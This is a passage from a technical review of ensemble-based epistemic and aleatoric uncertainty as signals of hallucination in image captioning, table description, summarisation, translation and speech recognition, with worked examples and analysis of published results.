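Suppose 20% of birthday questions are about people missing from the training data, and the model is certain of a random date for each of them. All of the model's probability is on question-answer pairs above the threshold, but the training distribution puts only about 80% of its probability on those pairs, so δ is about 0.20. The lower bound then falls to about zero or below and guarantees nothing, although the model is wrong about almost all of the missing people. If the model instead gives each date a probability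 of 1/365 for the missing people, every date falls below the threshold of 1/364, and δ is zero. A model with a small δ must therefore spread its probability almost evenly over the possible dates when it doesn't know a birthday, unless underconfidence about known birthdays cancels out its overconfidence about unknown ones.

The usual training loss is lower for the even spread. For an unknown birthday, a uniform prediction has an average loss of 5.90 nats, while putting 98% on one random date and sharing the rest equally has an average loss of 9.78 nats. Kalai and colleagues show more generally that if δ is not zero, a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities could lower the loss, so training should make δ small. But calibration could force a model to give probability to unseen and possibly false completions, as *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) points out.

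Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. The standard formula measures epistemic uncertainty by the disagreement between models, so with only one model it would count all of the uncertainty as aleatoric.

Kalai and colleagues call this kind of uncertainty epistemic because the training data lacks the necessary knowledge. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) also classifies the flatter distribution of a model that doesn't know an answer as epistemic. Both classifications fit the concept, since looking up the birthday would remove the uncertainty. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) uses the term "epistemic leakage" for the resulting problem, in which estimates of aleatoric uncertainty based on a model's answers also include the model's ignorance. Vashurin and colleagues make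 the related point that a single fixed model's estimated epistemic component is zero even if the uncertainty is present, because one set of weights cannot express it. The estimate is also zero for five ensemble members that all make the same uniform prediction, and there too it doesn't show that the uncertainty is absent.

Whether the uncertainty is labelled epistemic or aleatoric depends on where the averaging over possible dates happens. If 365 members were each certain of a different date, their averaged prediction would also be uniform, but all 5.90 nats would be epistemic. In the table's ensemble, each member has already averaged over the dates, so the uncertainty is labelled aleatoric. Five members could not represent this much ignorance as disagreement, because the epistemic part for five members can't exceed 1.61 nats.

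Calibration may therefore affect which component is high when a model lacks a fact. Calibrated members spread their probability over several answers, which raises the aleatoric component. Overconfident members each put nearly all their probability on one answer, which raises the epistemic component if their answers differ and leaves both components near zero if they agree. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show good calibration after initial training and worse calibration after reinforcement learning. So the useful component could change between these stages, even if the model's knowledge does not.

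*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes ignorance from variety among valid answers by changing the training data. The researchers collect two independent answers to each question and train a model to predict the first, and then the second given the first. If the model has learned that two answers are equally common, giving it one leaves that answer's probability at 0.5. If it hasn't learned a person's birthday, giving it the correct date raises that date's probability from 1/365 to 1.

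The detector divides the probability the model gives an answer before seeing it by the probability it gives the same answer afterwards. This ratio is 1 for the valid answers and 0.003 for the birthday. If the model is calibrated on pairs, one minus the average ratio is an upper limit on the share of its outputs that the true source would never produce. The limits are 0% and 99.7%, which match the error rates in the table. The method separates two cases that have the same epistemic score, but it requires training data with two independent answers per question.

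### Disagreement in the wrong places

Johnson and colleagues also show that an ensemble can underestimate its own error. They used images each labelled by more than 50 people, and the task was to predict what share of people chose each label. For an ensemble of eight networks, the average variance between members was 0.014, while the squared error of their mean prediction was 0.053. When they made the task harder by adding classes and scrambling the centre of each image, the error rose to 0.148 but the variance stayed at 0.014.

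These are variances for image labels rather than entropies for text, but the cause is general. If every ensemble member has the same limitation, they can all converge on the same poor prediction, and more training data will make them more certain of it.

Ensemble members can also disagree about which correct answer is more likely. If one member gives "bike" and "bicycle" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives 0.5 to each, the epistemic component is 0.10 nats even though both words suit the photograph. If five members are each certain of a different correct wording, it reaches 1.61 nats, the same as if each were certain of a different date. Members will agree on the probabilities only if each has enough data to learn how often people use each continuation, and there is little such data for rare inputs with many good continuations.

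The theoretical guarantees are also weaker for inputs with several acceptable answers. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) reports that Tomov and colleagues (2025) proved that ensemble-based scores are guaranteed to correlate with epistemic uncertainty only when aleatoric uncertainty is zero.

### What the test counts as an error

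The choice of target can favour one component even if the model is perfect. Staliūnaitė and colleagues give the question "What is it called when you mix up the letters of a word?", to which both "anagram" and "dyslexia" are valid answers. If a test accepts only "anagram", a model that gives the two answers equally often is marked wrong half the time, although neither answer is false.

When a question has N equally valid answers, a perfect model has an aleatoric component of log N, and its answer differs from a single reference answer with probability 1 − 1/N. That probability is 50% for two valid answers and 90% for ten. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) derives the same log N for a score based on the probability of the chosen answer, and explains that such scores make valid alternatives look like a gap in knowledge.

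Suppose a perfect model answers 100 questions, of which 50 have one valid answer and 50 have two. A test that accepts any valid answer marks none of its answers wrong, but a test with one reference answer per question marks about 25 wrong, all with an aleatoric score of 0.69. Of the 75 answers marked correct, 50 score zero and 25 score 0.69. Counting ties as half, the aleatoric component has an AUROC of 0.83. The epistemic component is zero everywhere, so its AUROC is 0.5. The aleatoric component therefore appears to detect errors well, even though none of the model's answers are hallucinations.

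These misses are part of the Bayes risk, so improving the model cannot reduce them. Their rate tracks entropy closely but not exactly. A perfect model that always picks the most likely answer misses 50% of references drawn from (0.5, 0.5), where the entropy is 0.69 nats. It misses 40% of those drawn from (0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), even though the entropy is higher, at 1.23 nats.

A user's unstated intention can have the same effect as a single reference. Kalai and colleagues give the example of someone who asks about phones, meaning landlines, but gets an answer about cellphones. Their definition of error depends only on the prompt and the response, so it excludes such cases, which they link to aleatoric uncertainty. A test that counts these cases as errors will favour the aleatoric component as a predictor of error.

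### When each component should win

A simple mixture of the cases gives exact conditions. Suppose the test accepts every valid answer. Among the correct outputs, a share c answers questions with one valid answer that every member knows, so both components are zero. The rest answer questions with two valid answers, on which every member is evenly split. The errors consist of a share d on which members are certain of different answers, a share u on which all members are uniform over many answers, and a share s of shared errors. Counting ties as half, the scores are

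AUROC (epistemic) = 0.5 + d/2

AUROC (aleatoric) = u + c(1 − u)/2

If every question has one valid answer, c is 1 and the aleatoric score becomes 0.5 + u/2. The epistemic component scores higher exactly when d is larger than u, meaning that conflicting guesses cause more errors than uniform ignorance. With d and u both at 0.4 and s at 0.2, the two components tie at 0.70. If half of the correct outputs come from questions with two valid answers, the epistemic component stays at 0.70 but the aleatoric component falls to 0.55. Total uncertainty scores 0.85 in that case because it detects both conflicting guesses and uniform ignorance.

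The epistemic component should therefore predict errors better in tasks with many acceptable continuations, if the test accepts them all and the ensemble members are trained separately and tend to commit to different guesses. Captioning has many acceptable continuations, and the test accepts them all if it counts an object as hallucinated only when it is absent from the photograph. The aleatoric component should predict errors better when questions have one right answer and the members either spread their probability over several answers when they don't know the right one or share so much training that they rarely disagree. It should also do better when several answers are valid but the test compares responses to a single reference.

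Experiments can test these predictions by changing one condition at a time. If the outputs and scores stay the same, accepting more valid answers as correct should lower the AUROC of the aleatoric component. Removing questions with several valid answers from such a test should raise it. Making the members more overconfident should shift detection towards the epistemic component, but only if their guesses differ. Shared errors limit the AUROC of every score. If they make up a fifth of all errors and have zero uncertainty, neither component nor their total can have an AUROC above 0.90.

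## Image captioning and table description

Xiao and Wang presented their study in April 2021 at the conference of the European Chapter of the Association for Computational Linguistics. It compares epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty in image captioning, a task that should favour epistemic uncertainty. A second set of experiments, on sentences that describe tables, uses total and epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty. The captioning models were trained on a single dataset and follow designs from 2017 and 2018, so the results describe much older systems than today's chatbots that accept images.

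### Four captioning models

The photographs come from MSCOCO, a public dataset in which people marked the objects in each picture and wrote about five captions for it. Xiao and Wang trained models of four designs on it. The simplest, FC, receives the image only once, before it starts writing. Att2In uses attention, which gives parts of the image different weights for each word. BUTD applies attention to objects and other prominent regions. The fourth is a Transformer, the design behind current language models. They combined five models of each design into an ensemble.

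To label hallucinations, they used a list of synonyms from earlier work by Rohrbach and colleagues. A program finds object words in a caption, such as "puppy", converts each to one of the dataset's object categories and counts the word as hallucinated if the photograph doesn't contain that object. A caption can therefore differ from the human captions without penalty, as long as the objects it mentions are in the photograph.

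But the program ignores context, so it can mistake the colour "orange" for the fruit, as Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*. It also misses any invented object that is not on the list. Random labelling errors like these weaken the labels' correlation with every uncertainty score.

### More uncertainty, more hallucination

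Xiao and Wang first grouped the object words by prediction entropy and measured the share of hallucinated words in each group. This share rose with uncertainty for all four model designs. The Transformer hallucinated least overall but had the highest rate at the most uncertain positions.

They then did the same for verbs such as "holding" and "eating". A synonym list could not be used to check whether a verb suited a photograph, so they judged 400 captions per model by hand. The table shows the percentage of unsuitable verbs at four of the six uncertainty levels.

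| Model | Up to 0.8 | 1.6–2.4 | 3.2–4.0 | Above 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FC | 0 | 2.3 | 15.7 | 31.0 |
| Att2In | 0 | 3.4 | 12.1 | 22.0 |
| BUTD | 0 | 1.9 | 17.2 | 25.5 |
| Transformer | 3.0 | 6.6 | 12.0 | 43.8 |

The highest figure may be based on very few verbs. Its unrounded value, 43.75%, would result from 7 unsuitable verbs out of 16, and with 16 verbs the 95% confidence interval would run from about 23% to 67%. The 3% of the Transformer's verbs that are unsuitable at the lowest uncertainty level are confident errors, which a threshold on uncertainty would miss.

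High uncertainty also occurs at correct words. The word "motorcycle" has an uncertainty of 4.80 for a photograph of a motorcycle covered in vines, compared with 0.58 for an ordinary motorcycle in a parking lot. When the model mistakes candles for a cake, "cake" has an uncertainty of 5.29. Xiao and Wang chose these cases by hand, so the examples illustrate the range of uncertainty but don't show how common such cases are.

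The verb counts use total uncertainty only. The comparison between the two components covers objects alone.

### The correlations

For the objects, Xiao and Wang computed the Pearson correlation between each component and the yes/no label for hallucination.

| Model | Epistemic | Aleatoric | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| FC | 0.313 | 0.299 | 0.014 |
| BUTD | 0.334 | 0.228 | 0.106 |
| Att2In | 0.360 | 0.268 | 0.092 |
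| Transformer | 0.269 | 0.131 | 0.138 |

The epistemic component has the stronger correlation in all four ensembles, but both correlations are weak. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variance that a straight-line relationship accounts for, which is 7 to 13% for the epistemic component and 2 to 9% for the aleatoric one.

Xiao and Wang give no confidence intervals, but the standard error of the gap would be roughly 0.012. This estimate uses the 7,328 objects mentioned in the BUTD captions and a correlation of 0.45 between the two components, taken from a similar captioning ensemble that Chae and Kim (2022) built for *Uncertainty-based Visual Question Answering*. The FC gap could then easily be chance, while the other three gaps are more than seven times their standard error. The estimate covers only the variation from which objects the test contains. Retraining an ensemble's five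 networks might also change the correlations, and one ensemble per design can't show by how much.

Even a fairly large difference in scores produces a weak correlation here, because only 5.5% of the objects in the BUTD captions were hallucinated. At that rate, a correlation of 0.334 means that hallucinated objects scored 1.5 standard deviations higher than correct ones on the epistemic component. The difference on the aleatoric component was 1.0 standard deviation. If both groups of scores followed bell curves of equal width, the AUROCs would be about 0.86 and 0.77, respectively. These are only rough estimates, because Chae and Kim's uncertainty scores had long upper tails.

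The correlation table leaves out total uncertainty, which could correlate with hallucination more strongly than either component does. If the FC components had a correlation of 0.45 with each other and the epistemic scores varied 0.3 times as much as the aleatoric ones, total uncertainty would have a correlation of 0.34 with hallucination, higher than both components. For BUTD, the same assumptions give 0.28, between the two components. Xiao and Wang's claim that the epistemic component is more indicative than total uncertainty therefore depends on a different experiment, in which they changed how the models select words.

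### Penalising uncertainty during decoding

Beam search is a decoding procedure that keeps several unfinished captions, called candidates. At each step it extends every candidate by every possible token, scores the results by log probability and keeps the best few. Xiao and Wang subtracted a penalty from the score:

score(y) = log p(y | x) − λ u(y | x)

Here u(y | x) is the uncertainty accumulated over candidate y, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The uncertainty can be aleatoric, epistemic or total. When λ is zero, the procedure is ordinary beam search.

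Suppose that "a vase of flowers on a table" has a log probability of −5.0 and an epistemic uncertainty of 0.10, while "a vase of white flowers" has −5.8 and 0.03. With λ at 10, the scores are −6.0 and −6.1, so the first caption still scores higher. With λ at 20, they are −7.0 and −6.4, so the second does. In a similar real example from Xiao and Wang, ordinary beam search described a vase on a table, though the photograph had no table, and a λ of 20 produced "a vase filled with lots of white flowers".

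The penalty cannot directly replace a wrong word with a right one at the same position, because entropy is calculated for the position as a whole. After "on top of a", for example, "table" and "shelf" incur the same penalty. The search can only favour candidates that avoid uncertain positions, as the caption about white flowers does. This will probably remove some correct content along with the hallucinations, so the comparison between components depends on how much correct content each penalty removes.

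Xiao and Wang used weights from 10 to 80 for epistemic uncertainty and from 0.1 to 4 for aleatoric and total uncertainty, because the uncertainty values differ in size. The table shows results for the BUTD captions. Its last column, calculated from the rounded percentages, gives the number of correct object mentions lost for each hallucinated one removed.

| Penalty | λ | Objects mentioned | Hallucinated | Generic captions | Correct mentions lost per hallucination removed |
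|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 7,328 | 5.5% | 0% | – |
| Epistemic | 20 | 7,078 | 4.9% | 0.2% | 3.4 |
| Epistemic | 40 | 6,912 | 4.2% | 1.5% | 2.7 |
| Epistemic | 80 | 6,493 | 3.6% | 4.6% | 3.9 |
| Aleatoric | 0.4 | 7,051 | 5.1% | 0% | 5.4 |
| Aleatoric | 1.0 | 6,800 | 4.7% | 1.0% | 5.3 |
| Aleatoric | 4.0 | 4,349 | 4.1% | 28.4% | 12.3 |

Without a penalty, about 403 of the 7,328 object mentions were hallucinated and 6,925 were correct. The epistemic penalty at 40 left 290 hallucinated and 6,622 correct mentions. The aleatoric penalty at 4.0 reached almost the same hallucination rate as the epistemic penalty but left only 4,171 correct mentions. With the aleatoric penalty, more than a quarter of the captions were generic sentences such as "there is no image here to provide a caption for". If those sentences replaced captions with the average number of objects, they account for about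 2,080 of the 2,980 lost mentions, and the other captions must also have mentioned fewer objects.

This comparison uses the aleatoric penalty at its heaviest setting, where it does worst. At moderate weights the epistemic penalty still does better, but by less. With a weight of 1.0, the aleatoric penalty leaves 6,800 mentions, of which 4.7% are hallucinated, while interpolating between the epistemic results gives about 7,030 mentions at the same rate.

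Xiao and Wang suggest that an aleatoric penalty favours low entropy in every context, even where the data are varied. A busy street can be described well in many ways, so a caption of it is penalised wherever several words would fit. A stock sentence avoids most of that penalty because, once it has started, each word almost determines the next. The members of an ensemble should largely agree on the probabilities of ordinary descriptions of a familiar scene, so an epistemic penalty should steer the search away from them less.

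For all four designs, Xiao and Wang also measured caption quality with CIDEr, which scores similarity to human captions. CIDEr fell as any of the penalties grew, but the epistemic penalty gave the best trade-off between CIDEr and hallucination. This is their only comparison of total uncertainty with its components. The epistemic penalty had much larger weights, which suggests that epistemic values were small. If so, total uncertainty was mostly aleatoric, and penalizing it should have much the same effect as penalizing aleatoric uncertainty. They didn't test a sum with extra weight on the epistemic component, which might have done better than either component alone.

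The correlations measure whether hallucinated objects in finished captions tend to have higher uncertainty than correct ones, while the beam search penalty changes the captions themselves. Its effect therefore also depends on which alternatives are available and what is lost by choosing them. A component could rank errors well and still make a poor penalty if avoiding uncertain positions removed too much useful content. The beam search experiment can also compare the components at equal hallucination rates, so their different scales don't matter.

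The captioning results don't establish that epistemic uncertainty causes hallucination. The heaviest penalty on epistemic uncertainty shortened the BUTD captions from 9.31 to 9.12 words on average and removed 835 object mentions, and a caption that mentions fewer objects has fewer chances to be wrong. The share of mentions that were hallucinated also fell, which removing objects at random would not explain. But the penalty may have mainly removed objects near the ends of captions, where current models hallucinate more often. Comparing the penalty with a simple preference for short captions would have tested this.

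### Descriptions of tables

ToTTo is a dataset of Wikipedia tables. Annotators highlighted some cells in each table and edited a sentence to describe them. The model has to write such a sentence from the highlighted cells and the titles around them. Xiao and Wang trained a recurrent network with attention on 120,761 examples and tested it on the 7,700 in the validation set. They averaged the total uncertainty over each output sentence and compared three groups, each 5% of the outputs, from the bottom, middle and top of the range.

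| Average total uncertainty | Faithful | Fluent | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0.04–0.27) | 99.0% | 100% | 72.8 |
| Medium (0.83–0.89) | 78.9% | 87.3% | 31.5 |
| High (1.83–3.74) | 41.3% | 46.0% | 10.2 |

People judged fluency and faithfulness, meaning whether the table supports the facts in the sentence. BLEU measures overlap with the reference sentence on a scale from 0 to 100.

Faithfulness and fluency both drop steeply as uncertainty rises. More than half of the high-uncertainty sentences were not fluent, so the score may be detecting faulty sentences in general rather than invented facts. The groups are also far apart in uncertainty, and the results don't show how well uncertainty ranks the 85% of sentences outside them.

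About 17% of sentences with medium uncertainty covered more of the table than the reference did, compared with 8% at low uncertainty and 5% at high uncertainty. Xiao and Wang suggest that the references include some facts only sometimes, so the model is less certain about including them. This kind of uncertainty reflects variety among acceptable sentences, and penalizing total uncertainty would discourage the model from including true but optional facts.

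Xiao and Wang used only the epistemic penalty in the beam search experiment on ToTTo because it had worked better in captioning. People judged 100 randomly selected outputs at each setting.

| λ | Faithful | Fluent | Less coverage than the reference | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79% | 92% | 34% | 40.1 |
| 10 | 84% | 83% | 41% | 33.6 |
| 20 | 80% | 73% | 52% | 27.4 |

Faithfulness rose by five points with λ at 10 and fell back almost to its starting level with λ at 20. For two independent samples of 100, the standard error of the first change is

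√(0.79 × 0.21/100 + 0.84 × 0.16/100) = 0.055

or 5.5 percentage points. The gain is smaller than one standard error, and its 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 16. Judging the same 100 tables at both settings would not have made it conclusive. In the most favourable case, the penalty corrected five sentences and spoiled none, and five tosses of a fair coin all land the same way once in 16 tries. An experiment would need about 940 outputs per setting to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 79% to 84%.

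The penalty's harm to text quality is better established. Fluency fell by 19 points between the first and last settings, which is more than three standard errors, and BLEU fell by almost a third. In one example output, the model without a penalty wrote that Janet Gaynor won an Academy Award "for his performance in janet gaynor", and a λ of 10 removed that phrase. In another, a λ of 20 removed the correct information that an athlete had scored his points at the 2008 Olympics. The table results are therefore weak evidence that an epistemic penalty reduces hallucination, and they provide no comparison with an aleatoric penalty.

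### Later tests in captioning

No later study seems to have repeated the captioning comparison with the same measure of hallucination. Chae and Kim came closest. They trained an ensemble of Transformer captioners on MSCOCO, ran it on photographs from OK-VQA, a dataset of image questions that require outside knowledge, and applied the same formulas. They then compared each uncertainty component with the caption's similarity to a human one, measured with sentence embeddings. The correlation was −0.191 for the aleatoric component and −0.165 for the epistemic one, so the aleatoric component was a slightly better sign of a poor match.

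This order is the reverse of Xiao and Wang's, but comparing captions with a reference tends to favour the aleatoric component even when the captions are accurate. Chae and Kim also grouped captions by their share of hallucinated objects and found that both components rose with that share, but they report no correlation for either.

They then supplied the components to a model that answered questions about the photographs by weighing the image against outside knowledge. Adding the epistemic component alone raised accuracy from 31.15% to 31.93%, and adding the aleatoric one alone raised it to 31.28%. When the model also received the similarity score, the aleatoric component did better, with 32.45% against 31.64% for the epistemic one. On the 5,046 test questions, the differences between the two components are about 30 and 40 answers, too few to favour either.

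Current vision-language models write much longer captions, and most studies of them measure uncertainty with a single model. *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) measures each object's uncertainty as the negative logarithm of its probability and finds that most hallucinated objects have high uncertainty.

Chen and colleagues tested negative log probability and entropy on captions that six vision-language models wrote for 5,000 MSCOCO photographs. Entropy, which counts as aleatoric uncertainty when it comes from a single model, had an average AUROC of 0.72 for detecting hallucinated objects, ranging from 0.66 to 0.83 across the models. Negative log probability averaged 0.70.

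The object's position in the caption, counted in tokens from the start, is a much simpler score and did better. Its average AUROC was 0.80, although it uses no information about the image or the words. Hallucinations are more common late in a caption, possibly because the model infers new objects from those it has already mentioned. However, when Chen and colleagues used a prompt that led to earlier hallucinations, detectors that relied on position fell almost to chance. Entropy doesn't seem to depend on position in the same way, since removing the preceding sentences did not lower the entropy scores.

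Xiao and Wang did not control for a word's position in the caption. Their captions average only nine words, which limits how much position can matter, but the false table in their example comes at the end. If disagreement between ensemble members grows along a caption faster than the members' own entropies do, position could explain part of the epistemic component's advantage.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?*, found an AUROC of 0.38 for entropy, which is worse than guessing. They used 50 photographs, and only about 1.2% of the items they scored were hallucinated. That low share suggests that they scored every token rather than only the object words. Verbs and adjectives often have several good alternatives, so correct ones could easily have higher entropy than a false object. The result therefore doesn't contradict Chen and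 colleagues' result, but it shows how much the AUROC can depend on which words a study includes.

Other studies use the word "epistemic" for different quantities. *From Uncertainty to Trust* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) converts each patch of an image into a probability distribution over words and averages the distributions. It calls a patch's KL divergence from this average its epistemic uncertainty. The formula is the usual one, but patches of one image take the place of ensemble members. A patch with a high value differs from the rest of the image, perhaps because it contains something informative, such as a sign that reads "Berlin".

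Fang and colleagues hid some of the high-scoring patches at random, ran the model several times and chose each word by a vote across the runs. Compared with always choosing the most likely word, this lowered the share of mentioned objects that were hallucinated from 12.8% to 11.7% with LLaVA-1.5 and from 7.9% to 6.6% with InstructBLIP. The method doesn't use disagreement between models, and the main experiments don't include a version that selects patches by aleatoric uncertainty.

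*FUSE* (2026) uses the terms "epistemic" and "aleatoric" in nearly the reverse of their ensemble sense. It splits the variance of a vision-language model's responses according to an internal representation of the input. It calls the variation that remains when the representation is fixed epistemic, and the variation between representations aleatoric. In an ensemble, the variation that remains when the model is fixed is aleatoric. FUSE's results for "epistemic uncertainty" are therefore not evidence about the epistemic component of an ensemble. Vashurin and colleagues compare the ensemble components on images, but for question answering rather than captioning.

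### Summarisation

Summaries can also contain claims that their source does not support, and researchers have applied ensembles and related methods to summarisation. In *Should We Trust This Summary?*, Gidiotis and Tsoumakas (2021) ran one summarisation model many times, switching off random parts of it each time, and proposed withholding summaries with high uncertainty.

In *On Uncertainty Calibration and Selective Generation in Probabilistic Neural Summarization*, Zablotskaia, Phan and colleagues (2023) used deep ensembles of ten models, twice as many as Xiao and Wang. They ranked summaries by the averaged log probability of their tokens, removed the most uncertain ones and measured the quality of the rest with ROUGE, which counts overlap with a reference summary. Ensembles outperformed single models on BBC articles and Reddit posts but not on CNN and Daily Mail articles. They attribute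 this exception to the CNN and Daily Mail task being easier, since a single model is already fairly well calibrated on it and averaging can make the predictions underconfident.

These experiments don't separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty or label hallucinations. ROUGE is also a poor substitute for such labels on the BBC data, because the reference summaries sometimes contain information that is missing from the article. A summary with unsupported details can therefore score higher than a faithful one.

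Sridhar and Visser (2022), in *Improved Beam Search for Hallucination Mitigation in Abstractive Summarization*, ranked beam search candidates by a separate model's estimate of the probability that the source text entails them, without using uncertainty. Human judges preferred the results to those of the baselines on BBC and CNN/Daily Mail articles. This check can in principle catch an error that ensemble members share, because it compares the summary with the source instead of comparing the members with one another.

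## Translation and speech recognition

Translations and transcripts often have to be judged as a whole, which requires more than an uncertainty score for each word. At the 2021 International Conference on Learning Representations, Malinin and Gales presented an extension of the ensemble formula from tokens to sentences. In their tests, total uncertainty was best at finding poor outputs, while disagreement between models was best at recognising unfamiliar inputs in translation. Their systems are older than today's large language models, and most later tests use a single model instead of an ensemble.

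### Scoring a whole sentence

The entropy of a sentence is a sum over every sentence the model could write. Malinin and Gales's translation systems have a vocabulary of 40,000 tokens, so there are about 10¹²⁹ possible outputs of 28 tokens, far too many to sum over. They estimate the entropy from a few outputs, either random samples or the candidates that beam search keeps. Beam search lists each candidate once, however likely it is, so they weight the candidates by probability.

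They use two estimators. The *joint-sequence* estimator uses the probability of the whole output y, which has L tokens:

−(1/L) log p̄(y | x)

The *chain-rule* estimator averages the entropies of the next-token distributions along the output:

(1/L) Σₖ H(p̄(· | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁))

With enough random samples, both averages converge to the same total uncertainty. For a single output they can differ widely, because the joint-sequence estimator uses only the probabilities of the chosen tokens, while entropy also depends on the probabilities of tokens the system did not choose.

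Suppose two ensemble members translate the German "großes Haus". One gives "big" a probability of 0.9 and "large" 0.1, and the other gives each 0.5. For the second word, the first member gives "house" 0.9 and "home" 0.1, and the other again gives each 0.5, whatever the first word was. The ensemble's average is 0.7 for both "big" and "house". The table shows total uncertainty in nats per token.

| Output | Probability | Joint-sequence | Chain-rule |
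|---|---|---|---|
| big house | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| big home | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| large house | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| large home | 0.09 | 1.20 | 0.61 |
| Weighted average | – | 0.61 | 0.61 |

The joint-sequence score separates a likely translation from an unlikely one. The chain-rule score is the same for all four, so it measures how uncertain the task is but not how doubtful a particular answer is.

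### Why reverse mutual information

Disagreement over whole sentences is harder to estimate than total uncertainty. Mutual information is an average over the sentences that each ensemble member would generate by itself, so an exact estimate requires outputs from every member. Malinin and Gales also use a shortcut, which averages the token-level mutual information along the ensemble's own outputs. It needs no extra decoding, but it does not converge to the true mutual information. In the example, the shortcut gives 0.203 nats for the two words together, while the true value is 0.186 nats if one randomly chosen member generates both words. The true value is lower because the first word already gives some information about which member is generating the text, so the second word adds less.

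*Reverse mutual information* solves this problem by averaging over the ensemble's sentences instead of the members' sentences. For one output y, the joint-sequence estimate is

(1/M) Σₘ (1/L) log [p̄(y | x) / pₘ(y | x)]

The members assign probabilities of 0.01 and 0.25 to "large home", and the ensemble assigns it 0.09, so the estimate is 0.29 nats per token. The estimate for "big house" is 0.04. The weighted average over all four outputs is 0.12, which is the exact value. Outputs the ensemble has already produced are therefore enough to estimate this kind of disagreement.

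An ensemble can average its members' probabilities at each token or over the whole sentence. Token-level averaging gives "big house" a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, while sentence-level averaging gives (0.81 + 0.25)/2 = 0.53. Sentence-level averaging fits the Bayesian assumption that one set of weights produces the whole sentence, but token-level averaging gave slightly better outputs. On clean recordings, a single speech recogniser got 5.6% of words wrong, compared with 4.5% for sentence-level averaging and 4.2% for token-level averaging. Malinin and Gales suspect that token-level averaging suits beam search because beam search also works one token at a time. The uncertainty scores in the results below use token-level averaging.

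### Finding poor outputs

Malinin and Gales trained a deep ensemble of ten Transformers for English–German translation on 4.5 million sentence pairs from WMT'17, a public translation competition, and another ensemble of ten for English–French on 40.8 million pairs from WMT'14. They tested both ensembles on 3,003 news sentences. For speech recognition, they trained a deep ensemble of six networks on LibriSpeech, which contains 960 hours of people reading books aloud.

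They measured transcript quality by the share of wrong words and translation quality by BLEU, the overlap with a reference, but did not label hallucinations. Their test replaces outputs with the references, starting with the most uncertain. The *prediction rejection ratio* scores the resulting improvement on a scale where a random ordering gets 0 and a perfect one gets 100.

| Test data | Total, chain-rule | Total, joint-sequence | Mutual information, chain-rule | Reverse mutual information, joint-sequence |
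|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean audiobooks | 61.2 | 65.9 | 59.0 | 61.0 |
| Difficult audiobooks | 68.8 | 71.7 | 67.4 | 64.8 |
| Recorded meetings | 57.2 | 66.8 | 54.2 | 63.5 |
| English–German news | 28.1 | 45.8 | 27.3 | 28.9 |
| English–French news | 25.9 | 39.0 | 29.8 | 32.4 |

Joint-sequence total uncertainty detects poor outputs best on all five datasets. With only one output per input, it is the average negative log probability of the output's tokens under the ensemble, so computing it does not require separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

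Much of joint-sequence total uncertainty's lead over mutual information comes from the estimator. When both scores use the chain rule, total uncertainty beats mutual information by three points or less on four datasets and loses by almost four points on English–French. On medical sentences, which are unlike the training data, mutual information has a clearer lead over chain-rule total uncertainty, scoring 37.1 against 31.1 for German and about 35 against 17.3 for French. Joint-sequence total uncertainty still does best on these sentences, although for French it leads reverse mutual information by only 40.1 to 39.9.

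Dividing by sentence length is essential, since longer sentences accumulate more entropy. Without it, the best score on meetings falls from 66.8 to 26.6.

The translation scores are low partly because they depend on BLEU, and a good translation can share few words with the reference. Such mismatches tend to favour the aleatoric component, which is part of total uncertainty. Malinin and Gales never score the aleatoric component separately, so we can't tell from their results whether it would have beaten the epistemic one.

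Detection of individual wrong tokens was also tested, but only for speech recognition, because in translation a correct word in an unexpected place would count as an error. The measure was the area under the precision–recall curve, which for random guessing equals the error rate. On clean audiobooks, the chosen token's negative log probability scored 0.36, total entropy 0.35 and mutual information 0.33, compared with 0.04 for random guessing. On meetings, negative log probability scored 0.75, and total entropy and mutual information both scored 0.72.

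### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

The second task was to distinguish ordinary test inputs from out-of-distribution inputs, which differ from the training data. For the speech recogniser, the out-of-distribution inputs were difficult audiobooks, English meetings and French speech. For the English–German translator, they were transcripts of audiobooks, news sentences with their tokens in random order, and sentences in French or German instead of English. The table gives the AUROC, here the chance that an out-of-distribution input scores higher than an ordinary one.

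| Unfamiliar input | Total, chain-rule | Total, joint-sequence | Mutual information, chain-rule | Reverse mutual information, joint-sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech: difficult audiobooks | 0.769 | 0.763 | 0.766 | 0.761 |
| Speech: meetings | 0.965 | 0.979 | 0.949 | 0.974 |
| Speech: French | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Translation: audiobook transcripts | 0.660 | 0.741 | 0.732 | 0.750 |
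| Translation: scrambled English | 0.829 | 0.827 | 0.967 | 0.965 |
| Translation: French | 0.271 | 0.217 | 0.652 | 0.796 |
| Translation: German | 0.408 | 0.349 | 0.761 | 0.892 |

The choice of measure hardly matters in speech recognition. In translation, disagreement detects scrambled and foreign text much better than total uncertainty does. Total uncertainty does worse than guessing on French and German, because it is usually lower for them than for English.

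The cause is a fault that Malinin and Gales call *copy-through*, in which the ensemble copies a French sentence to the output with high confidence instead of translating it. To test this explanation, they fed chosen outputs into the decoder and measured its uncertainty about them. When they gave the English–German system a German source and its English translation, chain-rule total uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.98. When they used the German sentence as both source and output, the AUROC fell to 0.22. Chain-rule reverse mutual information still had an AUROC of 0.67 on the copies.

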